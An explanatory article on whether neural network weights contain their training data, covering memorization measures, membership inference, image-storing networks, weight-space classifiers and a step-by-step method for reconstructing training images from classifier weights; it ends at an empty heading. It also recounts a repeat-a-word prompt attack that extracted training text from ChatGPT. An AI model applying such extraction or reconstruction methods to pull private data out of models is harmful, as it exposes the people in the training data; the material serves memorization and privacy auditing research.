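# Whether neural network weights contain their training data, and what that means for memorization audits

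## What it means for weights to contain data

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on one example after another and adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. The result is a file of numbers. A small image network may have a few thousand weights, and a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions. Developers often publish these files. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, usually without the training data, so it is fair to ask whether the weights themselves contain that data.

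Several groups need to know whether a model's weights contain its training data. A hospital that trains a model on patient records wants to know whether anyone could extract those records from it. A developer who claims to have removed knowledge of dangerous biology from a model needs a way to show it. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that their models had memorized its articles.

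### How training data get into the weights

Take a language model. Training software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a run of tokens and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software compares this with the token that really came next and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The loss is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Calculus then gives a slope for each weight: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone moved a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step downhill,

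new weight = old weight − (step size × slope),

and the software goes on to the next batch of text.

Training on a sentence slightly adjusts a great many weights at once, rather than storing the sentence as text in the file. Each later sentence adds its own adjustments. The final weights are the random starting values plus the sum of all these adjustments, and the individual adjustments generally can't be recovered from the sum. Where texts have something in common, such as English grammar or the fact that Paris is in France, their adjustments point in similar directions and add up. Details peculiar to a single text are mostly lost, unless the text appears many times in the data or the model has spare capacity.

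Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, compare a trained model with a folder of JPEG images. A filesystem stores each image in its own part of the disk and keeps an index of their locations, so a user can list the images and open any of them. A model is not a database in this sense. It has no index, one weight can help represent many unrelated things, and there is no general way to list what the model has memorized or to find where a particular page is stored.

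A model that learns patterns can still contain specific texts. Anthropic argued roughly the opposite in a copyright case, describing its model's parameters as storing statistical correlations and not texts. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a pattern can be arbitrarily specific. For example, "regarded" follows "widely" in the opening of Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, and a model that learns enough patterns of that sort contains the book. The weights don't have to look like text to contain it, since the bytes of a PDF don't look like text either until software decodes them. The writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web", and Cooper and Grimmelmann add that the blur is uneven. Much of the text contributes only to the model's general statistics, but the model can reproduce some of it word for word.

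### Memorization, extraction and membership

Cooper and Grimmelmann define a model as having memorized a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece can be reconstructed from the model. They argue that such a model is a "copy" in the sense of copyright law. Under this definition, an output must reproduce a particular item in the training data, so depicting the same subject is not enough. Researchers who typed "Ann Graham Lotz" into the image generator Stable Diffusion got back a grainy but unmistakable version of one photograph from its training set, which is memorization. A user of another generator, DALL·E 3, got pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford. The character is recognizable, but the pictures are not memorized because the training set had no such picture to copy.

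Memorization is a property of the model, determined by training and independent of any prompt. Regurgitation and extraction are events. A model regurgitates when its output contains a near-exact copy of a training item, whatever the user intended. Extraction is regurgitation that the user intended to cause. Reconstruction is broader than both and means obtaining a training item from the model by any method, including calculation on the weights without a prompt. An operator can prevent regurgitation by placing a filter between the model and its users, but this doesn't change what the model has memorized.

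Membership inference only tries to decide whether a given item was in the training data. The simplest method computes the model's loss on the item and infers membership if the loss is below a cutoff, because models tend to predict text they trained on slightly better than similar text they didn't. The tester must already have the item, but the result can still do harm. For instance, if everyone in the training data was a patient at the same clinic, membership reveals that a person was a patient there. Membership inference can also succeed where extraction fails. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models for which membership inference scored 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5, while the extraction rate was zero.

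Arguments over whether a model "contains" its data tend to run three questions together:

- Encoding: do the weights encode the item at all?
- Recovery: can someone who does not already have the item get it out?
- Access: does recovery take only the model's outputs, or the weights themselves, or the weights plus further training, and how much effort does it take?

Weights can contain training data without anyone knowing it. In 2023 a team led by Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually began producing other text, some of it verbatim training data, and the team collected over ten thousand training examples for about $200. OpenAI had claimed that its training methods prevented this. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that the model had already memorized the material before the attack revealed it. A failed attack therefore proves little, and no known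 method can guarantee that a model has not memorized something in its training data.

Whether recovering a document from a model shows that the weights contain it depends on where the information comes from. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *Times* lawsuit by noting that one could read any article off a toothpick with a precise enough rule for measuring it, but that rule would have to contain the whole article. Cooper and Grimmelmann make the same point with ChatGPT, which will repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek* on request, but will equally well repeat a parody they had just invented, which it could only have taken from the prompt. The usual laboratory test is a harder case. A researcher gives the model the first fifty tokens of a training document and checks whether it continues with the next fifty. A match is good evidence of encoding, since a model would hardly ever get fifty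 tokens in a row right by luck. But the researcher already had the document, and someone who didn't know its opening might never find the prompt.

A chatbot customer can only send prompts, and the operator can filter the answers or cut the customer off. Someone with the weights on their own machine can compute the exact probability the model assigns to any text, run as many prompts as their computing budget allows, and train the model further. Once the weights are public, nobody can revoke this access.

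### Separating memorization from generalization

Morris and colleagues are more cautious than Cooper and Grimmelmann about inferring memorization from a model's output. Users can prompt a language model to produce almost any string, and the model can compute some strings without having memorized them. If the training data include the question "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?" and its 31-digit answer, a model that answers correctly may have stored the digits or may have calculated them.

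Their way round this is to measure memorization as compression. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, because a standard technique called arithmetic coding turns a text of probability *p* into about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of this kind of data, and count the bits that the trained model saves:

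memorized bits = log<sub>2</sub> (probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference model),

or zero where the reference model does better. If the reference gives a sentence a probability of 2<sup>−100</sup> and the trained model gives it 2<sup>−20</sup>, the trained model has memorized 80 bits of it. A reference that can multiply already predicts the digits of 2<sup>100</sup>, so they count for almost nothing. One weakness is that for real text the reference is a model trained on a larger collection that includes the same items. Whatever the reference has itself memorized then passes for generalization.

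"How much do language models memorize?" measures a model's total capacity by training it on random strings, which rules out generalization because there is no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. The models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of memorized bits rose and then leveled off at a limit roughly proportional to the number of parameters, about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-type models. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorized at most about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so file size is a poor guide to how much a model can memorize.

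On real text, models began to generalize at about the point where the data exceeded this capacity. With a large enough dataset, free of duplicates, the extraction rate on training text fell until it nearly matched the rate on unseen text. The successful extractions then resulted from the model predicting well, so an auditor would be wrong to count them as leaks.

### Why other studies give other figures

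Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured a storage capacity of 2 bits per parameter. Their models learned synthetic facts, such as the details of invented biographies, and the figure held even when they stored each weight in only 8 bits. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times in training reached 2 bits, while those that saw it 100 times reached about 1. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, showed their models each fact up to 40,000 times, tuned the training settings much more thoroughly, and got 2.04 to 2.19 bits on their larger sets of random facts. They argue that earlier researchers underestimated what transformers (the standard design for language models) can store because they trained too briefly and tuned too little. They may be right about how the number of facts grows with the width of a network,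 but their own figure, counted over all parameters, levels off close to the earlier one.

Part of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes from different counting rules. Basareh and colleagues count a dataset only if the model recalls it without error, whereas Morris and colleagues also count the bits saved on partly learned strings. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), a study of small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model, shows how much the counting rule matters. Its highest measurement was 2.00 bits per parameter. Some larger datasets gave a measurement of zero, although the adapters had learned something. On one model, training reduced the number of bits needed to encode an unseen random string from 1,068 to about 840. The measure still counted nothing because no training string needed fewer than 704 bits, the number required with blind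 guessing.

The lowest figure, about 0.785 bits per parameter, comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), which adapted the Morris method to two-layer networks learning random labels. Like the others, it was measured on one family of networks under one training schedule. All of these figures are lower bounds on what the networks could store, because gradient descent may not find the best possible weights.

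### The arithmetic for a 70-billion-parameter model

Llama 3.1 70B is an open-weight language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be about 250 gigabits, or 32 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation, because the random-string experiments used models of at most 20 million parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides some indirect support. It tested 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on obscure factual questions. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Li's explanation is that better training can fit a skill into fewer weights, but an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits to store in any model. These results suggest that large models keep storing more as they grow, though they don't give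 a figure in bits per parameter.

The training set is far larger than 32 gigabytes. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, which covers the whole family, gives about 15 trillion training tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 15.6 trillion for the biggest model. A capacity of 250 gigabits spread over 15 trillion tokens is 0.017 bits per token. In *LLMZip* (2023), an earlier Llama model compressed a sample of English to 0.709 bits per character, or 2.8 bits per token at roughly four characters per token. That is about 170 times the capacity available per token, before allowing for what the model uses for grammar, reasoning and everything else it has learned. The size of the training set also makes membership inference harder. Morris and colleagues predict that the simple loss test does no better than chance on an average item when a model has more than 100 training tokens per parameter,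 and this model had over 200.

A single novel, however, would take up very little of the model's capacity. Half a megabyte of plain text is about 500,000 characters, or 4 million bits uncompressed and some 350,000 bits at the *LLMZip* rate. The compressed text would use about one part in 700,000 of the model's capacity. Even at Song and Ye's 0.785 bits per parameter, there would be room for more than 150,000 such novels. The 0.017 bits per token is an average, and gradient descent doesn't divide capacity evenly, so a book that is often quoted and copied on the web gets far more than a page that appeared once. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that most models have not memorized most books, but that Llama 3.1 70B has memorized a few from beginning to end.

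## An image stored as a small network

The clearest case of weights containing data is an implicit neural representation, a small network trained to reproduce one signal, such as a photograph, a 3D shape or a video clip, so that its weights store that signal. Nobody disputes that a network trained this way on a photograph contains the photograph. Yet the weights look little like an image, and other software can fail badly to recognize the photograph in them, even though recovering it is trivial.

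### From pixel coordinates to colors

The network takes a position in the picture and gives the color at that position:

f(x, y) = (red, green, blue).

Training uses one image. The software runs the network at every pixel, compares the result with the true color, and adds up the squared differences:

loss = sum over all pixels of ‖f(x, y) − true color at (x, y)‖².

Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce this sum. To recover the picture, a program evaluates the trained network once for each pixel and fills in a grid. The program needs the network's layout and the picture's dimensions, neither of which depends on what the picture shows. Unlike Cowen's toothpick rule, the program contains no copy of the content, so the content must come from the weights.

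Most networks are poor at this job. Between its rounds of multiplication and addition, a network applies a simple function to each of its units, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Coordinate networks built with ReLU learn broad, smooth shapes easily and fine texture hardly at all. *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (2020) introduced a design called SIREN, which uses a sine instead:

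next layer = sin(W × previous layer + b),

where W holds the layer's weights and b its biases, which are constants added to each unit. Each unit in the first layer is then a wave running across the whole picture, and its two weights set the wave's direction and spacing. Later layers take sines of sums of waves, which produces finer patterns. In a test on a natural image, only SIREN and a ReLU network with specially encoded coordinates reproduced the picture accurately. The random starting weights need some care. *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026), a signal-processing overview, describes how SIREN draws them uniformly between −√(6/n) and √(6/n), where n is the number of inputs to the layer. This keeps the spread of values similar from layer to layer, so that training stays stable.

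### Two sizes

A small network for storing an image might have two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and one output for brightness. The first layer has 2 × 32 weights and 32 biases, the second has 32 × 32 weights and 32 biases, and the last has 32 weights and one bias. That makes 96 + 1,056 + 33 = 1,185 parameters, or 18,960 bits at 16 bits each. This is about three times the size of a 28 by 28 grayscale image, the format of the MNIST handwritten digits, which takes 784 × 8 = 6,272 bits.

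For a large photograph, by contrast, the network can be much smaller than the uncompressed image. A 768 by 512 image has 393,216 pixels and takes 9.4 million bits uncompressed. A budget of 0.3 bits per pixel allows about 118,000 bits, enough for about 7,400 parameters of 16 bits. In *COIN*, Dupont, Goliński and colleagues (2021) fitted a network of about this size to each of 24 standard test photographs. Each network had ten layers of 28 sine units and an output layer, for a total of 7,479 parameters and a file just under 15 kB. They trained each network for 50,000 steps with 32-bit weights, then rounded the weights to 16 bits with almost no loss of quality. Rounding to 8 bits reduced quality enough to cancel the benefit of the smaller file.

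COIN beat JPEG at low bit rates. On one photograph at 0.15 bits per pixel, the typical error works out to 3.7% of the brightness range, compared with 5.8% for JPEG. At 0.3 bits per pixel the two performed about equally, and the best compression methods did much better than either. Other learned image formats need a 10 to 40 MB decoder on the receiving device, which contains general information about images, while COIN's small file is the entire network.

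Later formats in this family store much of the picture outside the weights. According to *LANCE* (2026), Cool-Chic, a successor to COIN, keeps most of the image information in grids of numbers laid out like the picture, and a small network turns the grids into colors. *Multi-scale Image Representation Compression* (Peng, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores both the grids and the network's weights, and trains them together for the smallest file at a given quality. At equal quality, its files are 10.5% smaller than those of VVC, a leading conventional standard, but encoding one image takes about an hour. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a survey, lists further obstacles to everyday use: sending parameters requires new numerical formats, and different devices must decode them identically.

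### Treating each function as a data point

In *From data to functa*, Dupont, Kim and colleagues (2022) proposed training other models directly on collections of fitted functions, which they call "functa". Thousands of weights per image would be an awkward input, so they use one base network for the whole collection and a short vector for each image, typically of 256 or 512 numbers. The base network learns what the images have in common, and each vector shifts the values inside the network so that it outputs that image. They train the base network so that three steps of gradient descent are enough to find the vector for a new image.

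A color image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, 48 times as many as a 256-number vector. But the vector is useless without the base network. If the collection consists of faces, the base network holds the general appearance of a face, and the vector holds only what distinguishes this particular face. The base network has much the same role as the reference model of Morris and colleagues.

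### Why the weights do not look like the picture

Someone who opens a COIN file sees several thousand small decimals and nothing that resembles a photograph. One reason is that every weight contributes to the color of every pixel, so no weight corresponds to a particular place in the picture. When Peng and colleagues compressed their files, they could predict each number in the image-like grids from its neighbors, but they needed a different method for the weights, which had no comparable spatial structure.

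Another reason is that the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. Take a tiny network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = 3 sin(2x + 1) + 5 sin(7x).

Writing the second term first changes the order of the numbers in the file and leaves the function alone. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, give the general rule, which Robert Hecht-Nielsen had observed in 1990. Let a network compute W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is the activation function, and let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list. Replace W₁ with PᵀW₁ and W₂ with W₂P. Because σ acts on each unit separately, the reordering passes through it and cancels:

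W₂P σ(PᵀW₁x) = W₂PPᵀ σ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

The units within each hidden layer can be reordered independently of the other layers. The 1,185-parameter network therefore has 32! × 32!, or about 7 × 10<sup>70</sup>, orderings that all produce the same image, and the COIN network has nearly 10<sup>295</sup>.

The weights of a sine network can change in even more ways without changing the image. Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Generalization of Weight Space Networks via Augmentations* that 3 sin(2x + 1) equals −3 sin(−2x − 1), so signs can flip in pairs. Adding a multiple of π to a neuron's bias also leaves the output unchanged, provided the neuron's outgoing weights change sign when the multiple is odd, so infinitely many weight files can store the same image. Qiu, Sonis and Shen (2026) add in *Ensuring Semantics in Weights of Implicit Neural Representations* that training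 twice on the same image can produce different solutions that no reordering of neurons will match up. Comparing two weight files number by number therefore can't establish that they store different images.

### Classifying pictures from weights alone

The easy way to find out what such a network stores is to run it and look at the image it produces. Weight-space learning trains one network to take the weights of other networks as input. A classifier trained this way has the harder task of deciding from the weights alone whether the stored image is, say, a 3 or an 8.

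A standard network does badly because it treats each position in the list as meaningful. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) tried training one on reordered copies of the weights, and it still lost to networks with the symmetry built in. The building block of those networks is an equivariant layer, meaning that if the input units change order, the outputs change order in the same way and are otherwise unaffected. A simple example updates every unit with the rule

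new value = a × own value + b × average over all units in the layer.

The average doesn't depend on the order, and every unit uses the same a and b, so averaging over the units at the end gives an invariant result, meaning one that is the same for every ordering. Navon and colleagues worked out all the linear layers that respect the symmetry of a full set of weight matrices, and showed that they can be built from averaging or summing, copying values across units, and ordinary dense layers. The layers must not ignore order altogether, because shuffling weights without keeping each unit's incoming and outgoing connections together changes the image. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) describes such shuffles as "false" symmetries.

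The table gives classification accuracy on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). Each dataset has ten classes, so random guessing is right about 10% of the time. The figures come from *Weight-Space Mixture-of-Experts for Implicit Neural Representation Classification* (Janik and Byra, 2026), whose method holds the current record on all three.

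| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network on the raw weights | 17.6% | 19.9% | 11.4% |
| Navon and colleagues | 85.7% | 67.1% | 34.5% |
| Janik and Byra, class labels not used in fitting | 97.9% | 87.6% | 55.4% |
| Janik and Byra, class labels used in fitting | 99.1% | 90.7% | 65.0% |

A larger version scored 69.1% on CIFAR-10. Janik and Byra's best score on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes of ordinary photographs, was 26.7%. They acknowledge that classifiers that work on pixels still do better on large datasets.

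These scores are a poor measure of how much of the picture the weights hold. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 65.0% accuracy, the fitted networks reproduced their pictures with a typical error of roughly 2.6% of the brightness range, yet the classifier still got about a third of them wrong. The standard network in the top row did little better than guessing, even though anyone could have redrawn the pictures from the weights it was given. If an auditor trains a detector on a model's weights and finds nothing, the weights may still contain training data.

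The failures don't seem to come from a lack of expressive power either. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) proves that the prominent symmetric designs can all approximate the same functions, provided no two units in a layer have the same bias, which is almost always true in practice. It also proves that these designs can approximate any continuous property of the stored function to any desired accuracy. The difficulty is learning such an approximation from a limited number of examples.

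Shamsian and colleagues found this with 3D shapes. On ModelNet40, a collection of shapes in 40 categories, a classifier given the weights of networks fitted to the shapes scored 16%, while networks given points on the shapes' surfaces scored 90%. The weight classifier was memorizing individual weight files instead of learning what different files for the same shape have in common. Fitting ten networks to each shape, from ten random starting points, raised its score to 30%. Smaller classifiers didn't help. Qiu and colleagues ran the reverse test by reducing the number of networks per digit for an earlier method, which had scored 92.9% on MNIST with ten. It scored 61.3% with one.

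Qiu and colleagues reached 87.6% on ModelNet40, and 94.3% and 69.8% on two smaller shape collections, by controlling how the weights were produced. They trained a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network, to turn a short code for each shape into a full set of weights, so that similar shapes get similar weights. Janik and Byra also control the weights, by starting every fit from the same learned weights and classifying the change from that starting point. Both methods work well on weights that their own software produced, but neither result shows that a classifier could do the same with networks that a stranger had fitted from unknown starting points.

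### Weights as a data format

In *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe trained weights as "a new data modality", alongside images and text. They divide the field into understanding the symmetries of weights, learning compact descriptions of them, and generating new ones. Most of this work concerns ordinary trained models, and includes predicting a model's accuracy without running it. They list scaling the methods to large models as one of several open questions.

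Several projects in 2026 used weights as stored records. One of them, *inr2action* (Alhashishi, Margadji and Pattinson, 2026), gave a simulated robot a memory by fitting a small video network to each episode from a shared starting point and storing the difference between the fitted and starting weights. A language model then answered multiple-choice questions about the episode from the weight difference, without being given any frames. It got 47.2% right overall (chance was 34.6%), with 69.1% on whether the gripper was closed (chance 50%) but only 33.0% on the exact goal of the task (chance 29.5%). Replacing the stored difference with random noise lowered the score by 11.4 points, so some of the information came from the episode. With networks fitted from random starting points, the language model could extract nothing useful. The record is the same size for a hundred frames as for a hundred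 thousand, which saves memory, but a long episode must lose detail.

*Molecular Representations in Implicit Functional Space via Hyper-Networks* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) represents a molecule as a function from points in space to physical quantities such as density. The system predicts the molecule's properties directly from the function's weights, without ever evaluating the function. In *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026), by contrast, the classifier's training includes decoding the weights back into the original image, so that the features it learns stay close to that image.

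Janik and Byra's suggestion that storing data as weights could help with privacy is doubtful. They give the example of medicine, where institutions can't freely share raw records, but a hospital that sends out a network fitted to a scan has sent the scan, at whatever quality the fit achieved, because the recipient can recover it by evaluating the network at every pixel. Sending just the change in weights from a shared starting point protects the scan only from people who don't have the starting point, and every institution that fits such networks must have it.

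### How far the analogy goes

Much of this applies to ordinary models. Han and colleagues note that hidden units can also change places in image classifiers and the attention layers of language models. Two models can therefore hold the same memorized text in files with no numbers in common.

The analogy fails for recovering training data. The photograph's network has 393,216 relevant inputs, all of them known, and running the network on every one returns the whole picture. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10<sup>250</sup> possible fifty-token prompts, and nobody has a list of the ones that produce memorized text. An image classifier takes pictures as input and outputs only labels, so no query returns a training picture, and recovering one requires calculation on the weights.

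The training also differs. COIN trains a network on one photograph for 50,000 steps, so no other data affects the weights, and whoever trains the network can measure the remaining error exactly. Developers of classifiers and language models usually want them to do well on new inputs rather than reproduce old ones, and may not know which of the many training items the weights retain.

The hypernetwork of Qiu and colleagues falls between the two cases, since one set of weights serves a whole collection of images and each image has its own code. If someone published the hypernetwork but kept the codes private, an outsider who already had a picture could search for a code that reproduces it, but finding one wouldn't prove that the picture was in the training data. Qiu and colleagues froze the hypernetwork and ran this search on digits that weren't in the training data, and it worked. The average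 error was 0.0227 on training digits and 0.0308 on new ones. Membership inference relies on gaps like this, although some of this one may come from the different ways of fitting the two sets of codes.

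## Recovering training images from a classifier's weights

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) reconstructed dozens of training images from the weights of small image classifiers, which output only labels. Training adds many adjustments to the weights, and nobody can generally separate them afterward. But in these networks the sum approaches a known form, which gives an attacker equations to solve for the images.

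### Why the weights become a sum over a few images

The classifiers sort images into two classes. The network Φ takes an image x and outputs a single number, positive for one class and negative for the other. Each training image xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, so yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ), where θ stands for all the weights, is positive when the network classifies the image correctly. The smallest of these values over the training set is the margin, and the images that attain it are "on the margin". Training minimizes the sum over all images of

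log(1 + e^(−yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ))).

The method also requires the network to be homogeneous, meaning that multiplying every weight by a positive number α multiplies the output by α^L for some fixed L. Ordinary ReLU networks have this property if they have no skip connections (links that bypass a layer) and no biases after the first layer. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up the weights lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit while their direction, meaning the ratios between them, converges.

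An image's loss shrinks exponentially as its output moves away from zero. Late in training, the images on or near the margin therefore supply almost all of the gradient, and gradient descent keeps adding multiples of their gradients until these swamp the random starting values. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, and later Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, made this precise for gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that the direction of the weights converges to one that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, of this problem:

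minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

The attack rests mainly on the stationarity condition:

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇<sub>θ</sub>Φ(θ; xᵢ).

Here ∇<sub>θ</sub>Φ(θ; xᵢ) is the gradient of the output at image xᵢ, a list with one slope for each weight. The multiplier λᵢ is the amount that image i contributes. It is never negative, and it is zero for every image that isn't on the margin, so the attack can at best recover the images on the margin.

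### Solving for the images

The attacker knows θ and the network's layout, and treats the images and multipliers as unknowns. The number of training images, n, is also unknown, but an upper bound is enough, because surplus candidates can have multipliers of zero. The search goes as follows:

1. Fill at least 2n candidate images with random noise, label half of them +1 and half −1, and give each a random multiplier between 0 and 1.
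2. Compute the weighted sum of gradients at the candidates, subtract it from the real weights, and add up the squared differences.
3. Add a penalty for negative multipliers and, for images, a penalty for pixel values outside the permitted range.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the candidates and multipliers so that the total falls, keeping θ fixed, and repeat from step 2.

Haim and colleagues ran this search for 100,000 rounds. The slope of a ReLU is a step function, and because it is flat on both sides of the step, gradient descent can't use it to tell which way to move. They replaced the slope with a smooth curve during the search.

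The first test used 20 points on a circle with alternating labels. The method recovered all 20, with a little noise, without assuming anything about where they lay. Model inversion, an older technique that searches for inputs that produce the most extreme outputs, found seven. On photographs and digits, model inversion produced blurry class averages.

### Four million equations for 1.5 million pixel values

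A 32 by 32 pixel color image contains 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so 500 such images contain 1,536,000. A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has 3,072 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 biases in the first layer, 1,000 × 1,000 weights in the second and 1,000 in the last, or 4,074,000 parameters in total. The stationarity condition must hold for each parameter, which gives about 4 million equations for 1.5 million pixel values and 500 multipliers. Even with 1,000 candidate images, there are more equations than unknowns.

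This surplus doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because the equations may all depend on the images in the same limited way. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out what the equations determine in networks with one hidden layer. If the hidden units apply no activation function, the equations depend on the training images only through the sum Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢ. For these color images, that sum is 3,072 numbers, however many equations there are. A uniform image with value 0.2 and another with value 0.8 would give the same sum as two uniform images with value 0.5, if the labels and multipliers were equal. If the units square their input, the equations determine slightly more, but still only a table of products of pixel values summed over the images.

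With cubes or higher powers, the equations can determine the individual images on the margin. Shen and colleagues' proof requires the images to be linearly independent and of equal length, and the hidden layer to be wide enough. For cubes, that means at least d(d + 1)/2 hidden units for images of d numbers, a width they describe as moderate. The color images above would require 4.7 million units, while the networks that Haim and colleagues attacked had 1,000 per layer. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) proves uniqueness for another simplified model when the parameters far outnumber the pixel values, but it assumes the attacker already knows the space that the training images span inside the network. Neither theorem covers the ReLU classifiers in the experiments.

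### How many images came back

Haim and colleagues trained one classifier to separate odd from even digits using 500 MNIST images, and another to separate animals from vehicles using 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. Both labeled every training image correctly, and they scored 88.0% and 77.6% respectively on new images. The recovered pictures were noisy but closely resembled particular training images, and the good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the theory predicts. Viewing the first-layer weights directly as pictures revealed far less, with at most three or four of the 1,000 units resembling a training image.

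Researchers usually score a recovered image by its structural similarity (SSIM) to the training image, where 1 means identical. They count anything above 0.4 as a good reconstruction, a rule of thumb based on what looks similar to a person. In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) counted 40 good reconstructions out of 500 for a two-class CIFAR-10 network of the same design.

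Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with different settings, which gave 100,000 candidates per network, many of them noise. To find the good reconstructions, they compared every training image with all the candidates and averaged the closest matches. The results are good evidence that the weights encode the images, and an auditor who holds the training data could do the same. An outsider would have to pick a few dozen real pictures out of 100,000 without knowing what to look for. Computing is a smaller obstacle, since each run takes about half an hour on one graphics processor.

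The original attack was also limited to networks with two classes and at most 1,000 training images, and it failed on convolutional networks, a standard design for images. The first layer had to start from very small random weights (standard deviation 0.0001). With ordinary starting weights, the attack recovered poorer images, even from networks trained on only 10 or 50. Some of the theory's other assumptions mattered less, since the attack also worked on a network with biases in every layer and on one trained in small batches.

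### Weight decay makes the attack easier

Buzaglo and colleagues removed the need for tiny starting weights by attacking networks trained with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. It adds a term to the loss:

total loss = Σᵢ ℓ(Φ(θ; xᵢ), yᵢ) + (w/2)‖θ‖²,

where ℓ is the loss on one image and w is the strength of the decay. Training has converged when the slope of the total is zero, which means that

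θ = −(1/w) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇<sub>θ</sub>Φ(θ; xᵢ),

where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output on image i. This is again a weighted sum of gradients at the training images, but it holds at any such point instead of only in the limit of endless training. The decay also erases the random starting values, which would otherwise remain in the weights as a term that the attacker can't explain. The derivation doesn't depend on the kind of loss, so the same attack works on networks trained to predict a number instead of a class.

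For some strengths of weight decay, the attack recovered considerably more images than from networks with tiny starting weights. It also worked on a small convolutional network. A network with ten classes gave 101 good reconstructions out of 500, compared with 40 for two classes, probably because more classes put more images on a margin. The ten-class network classified only 32% of new images correctly.

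The number of training images still matters greatly. With 10 images, the attack recovered all of them from a network with modest hidden layers. With 500, it recovered no more than 8% from any network in the same experiment. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) also reports better reconstructions from wider networks, at 100 data points. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023) made the largest attempt, reported in *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks*, a shorter first version of the work. They attacked a network with hidden layers of 10,000 units, trained on 5,000 images in 100 classes, and only a few dozen images passed the 0.4 threshold. That network had about 132 million parameters for 15 million pixel values, a much larger surplus of equations than in the 500-image case, so a shortage of equations can't explain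 the low yield.

### Networks with built-in symmetries

Reordering a network's hidden units does not prevent reconstruction, because the gradients change order along with the weights and the equations stay the same. Some networks are designed to give exactly the same output for an image and its mirror image, or for all its rotations. This symmetry hinders reconstruction, because every symmetric copy of a training image solves the equations equally well.

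An attacker could use any of the transformed copies of a training image, but Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* that the search tends to end near the average of these copies. For mirror symmetry, this average is the training image blended with its reflection, which loses much of the detail. They prove that a candidate that becomes symmetric during gradient descent stays symmetric, and they think this helps explain why the search drifts toward the average.

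They tried two remedies. One changes the update rule to push candidates away from the symmetric average. The other generates each candidate with an untrained convolutional network, which favors smooth, natural-looking pictures. On 50 MNIST digits with mirror symmetry, the average dissimilarity score (lower is better) was 0.464 for the standard attack, 0.429 with the new update rule and 0.285 with the convolutional network. On 50 CIFAR-10 images, the new update rule worsened the score from 0.346 to 0.369. The convolutional network helps by adding an assumption about what images look like, and critics of the whole method have focused on assumptions of this kind.

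### Other training sets that fit the same weights

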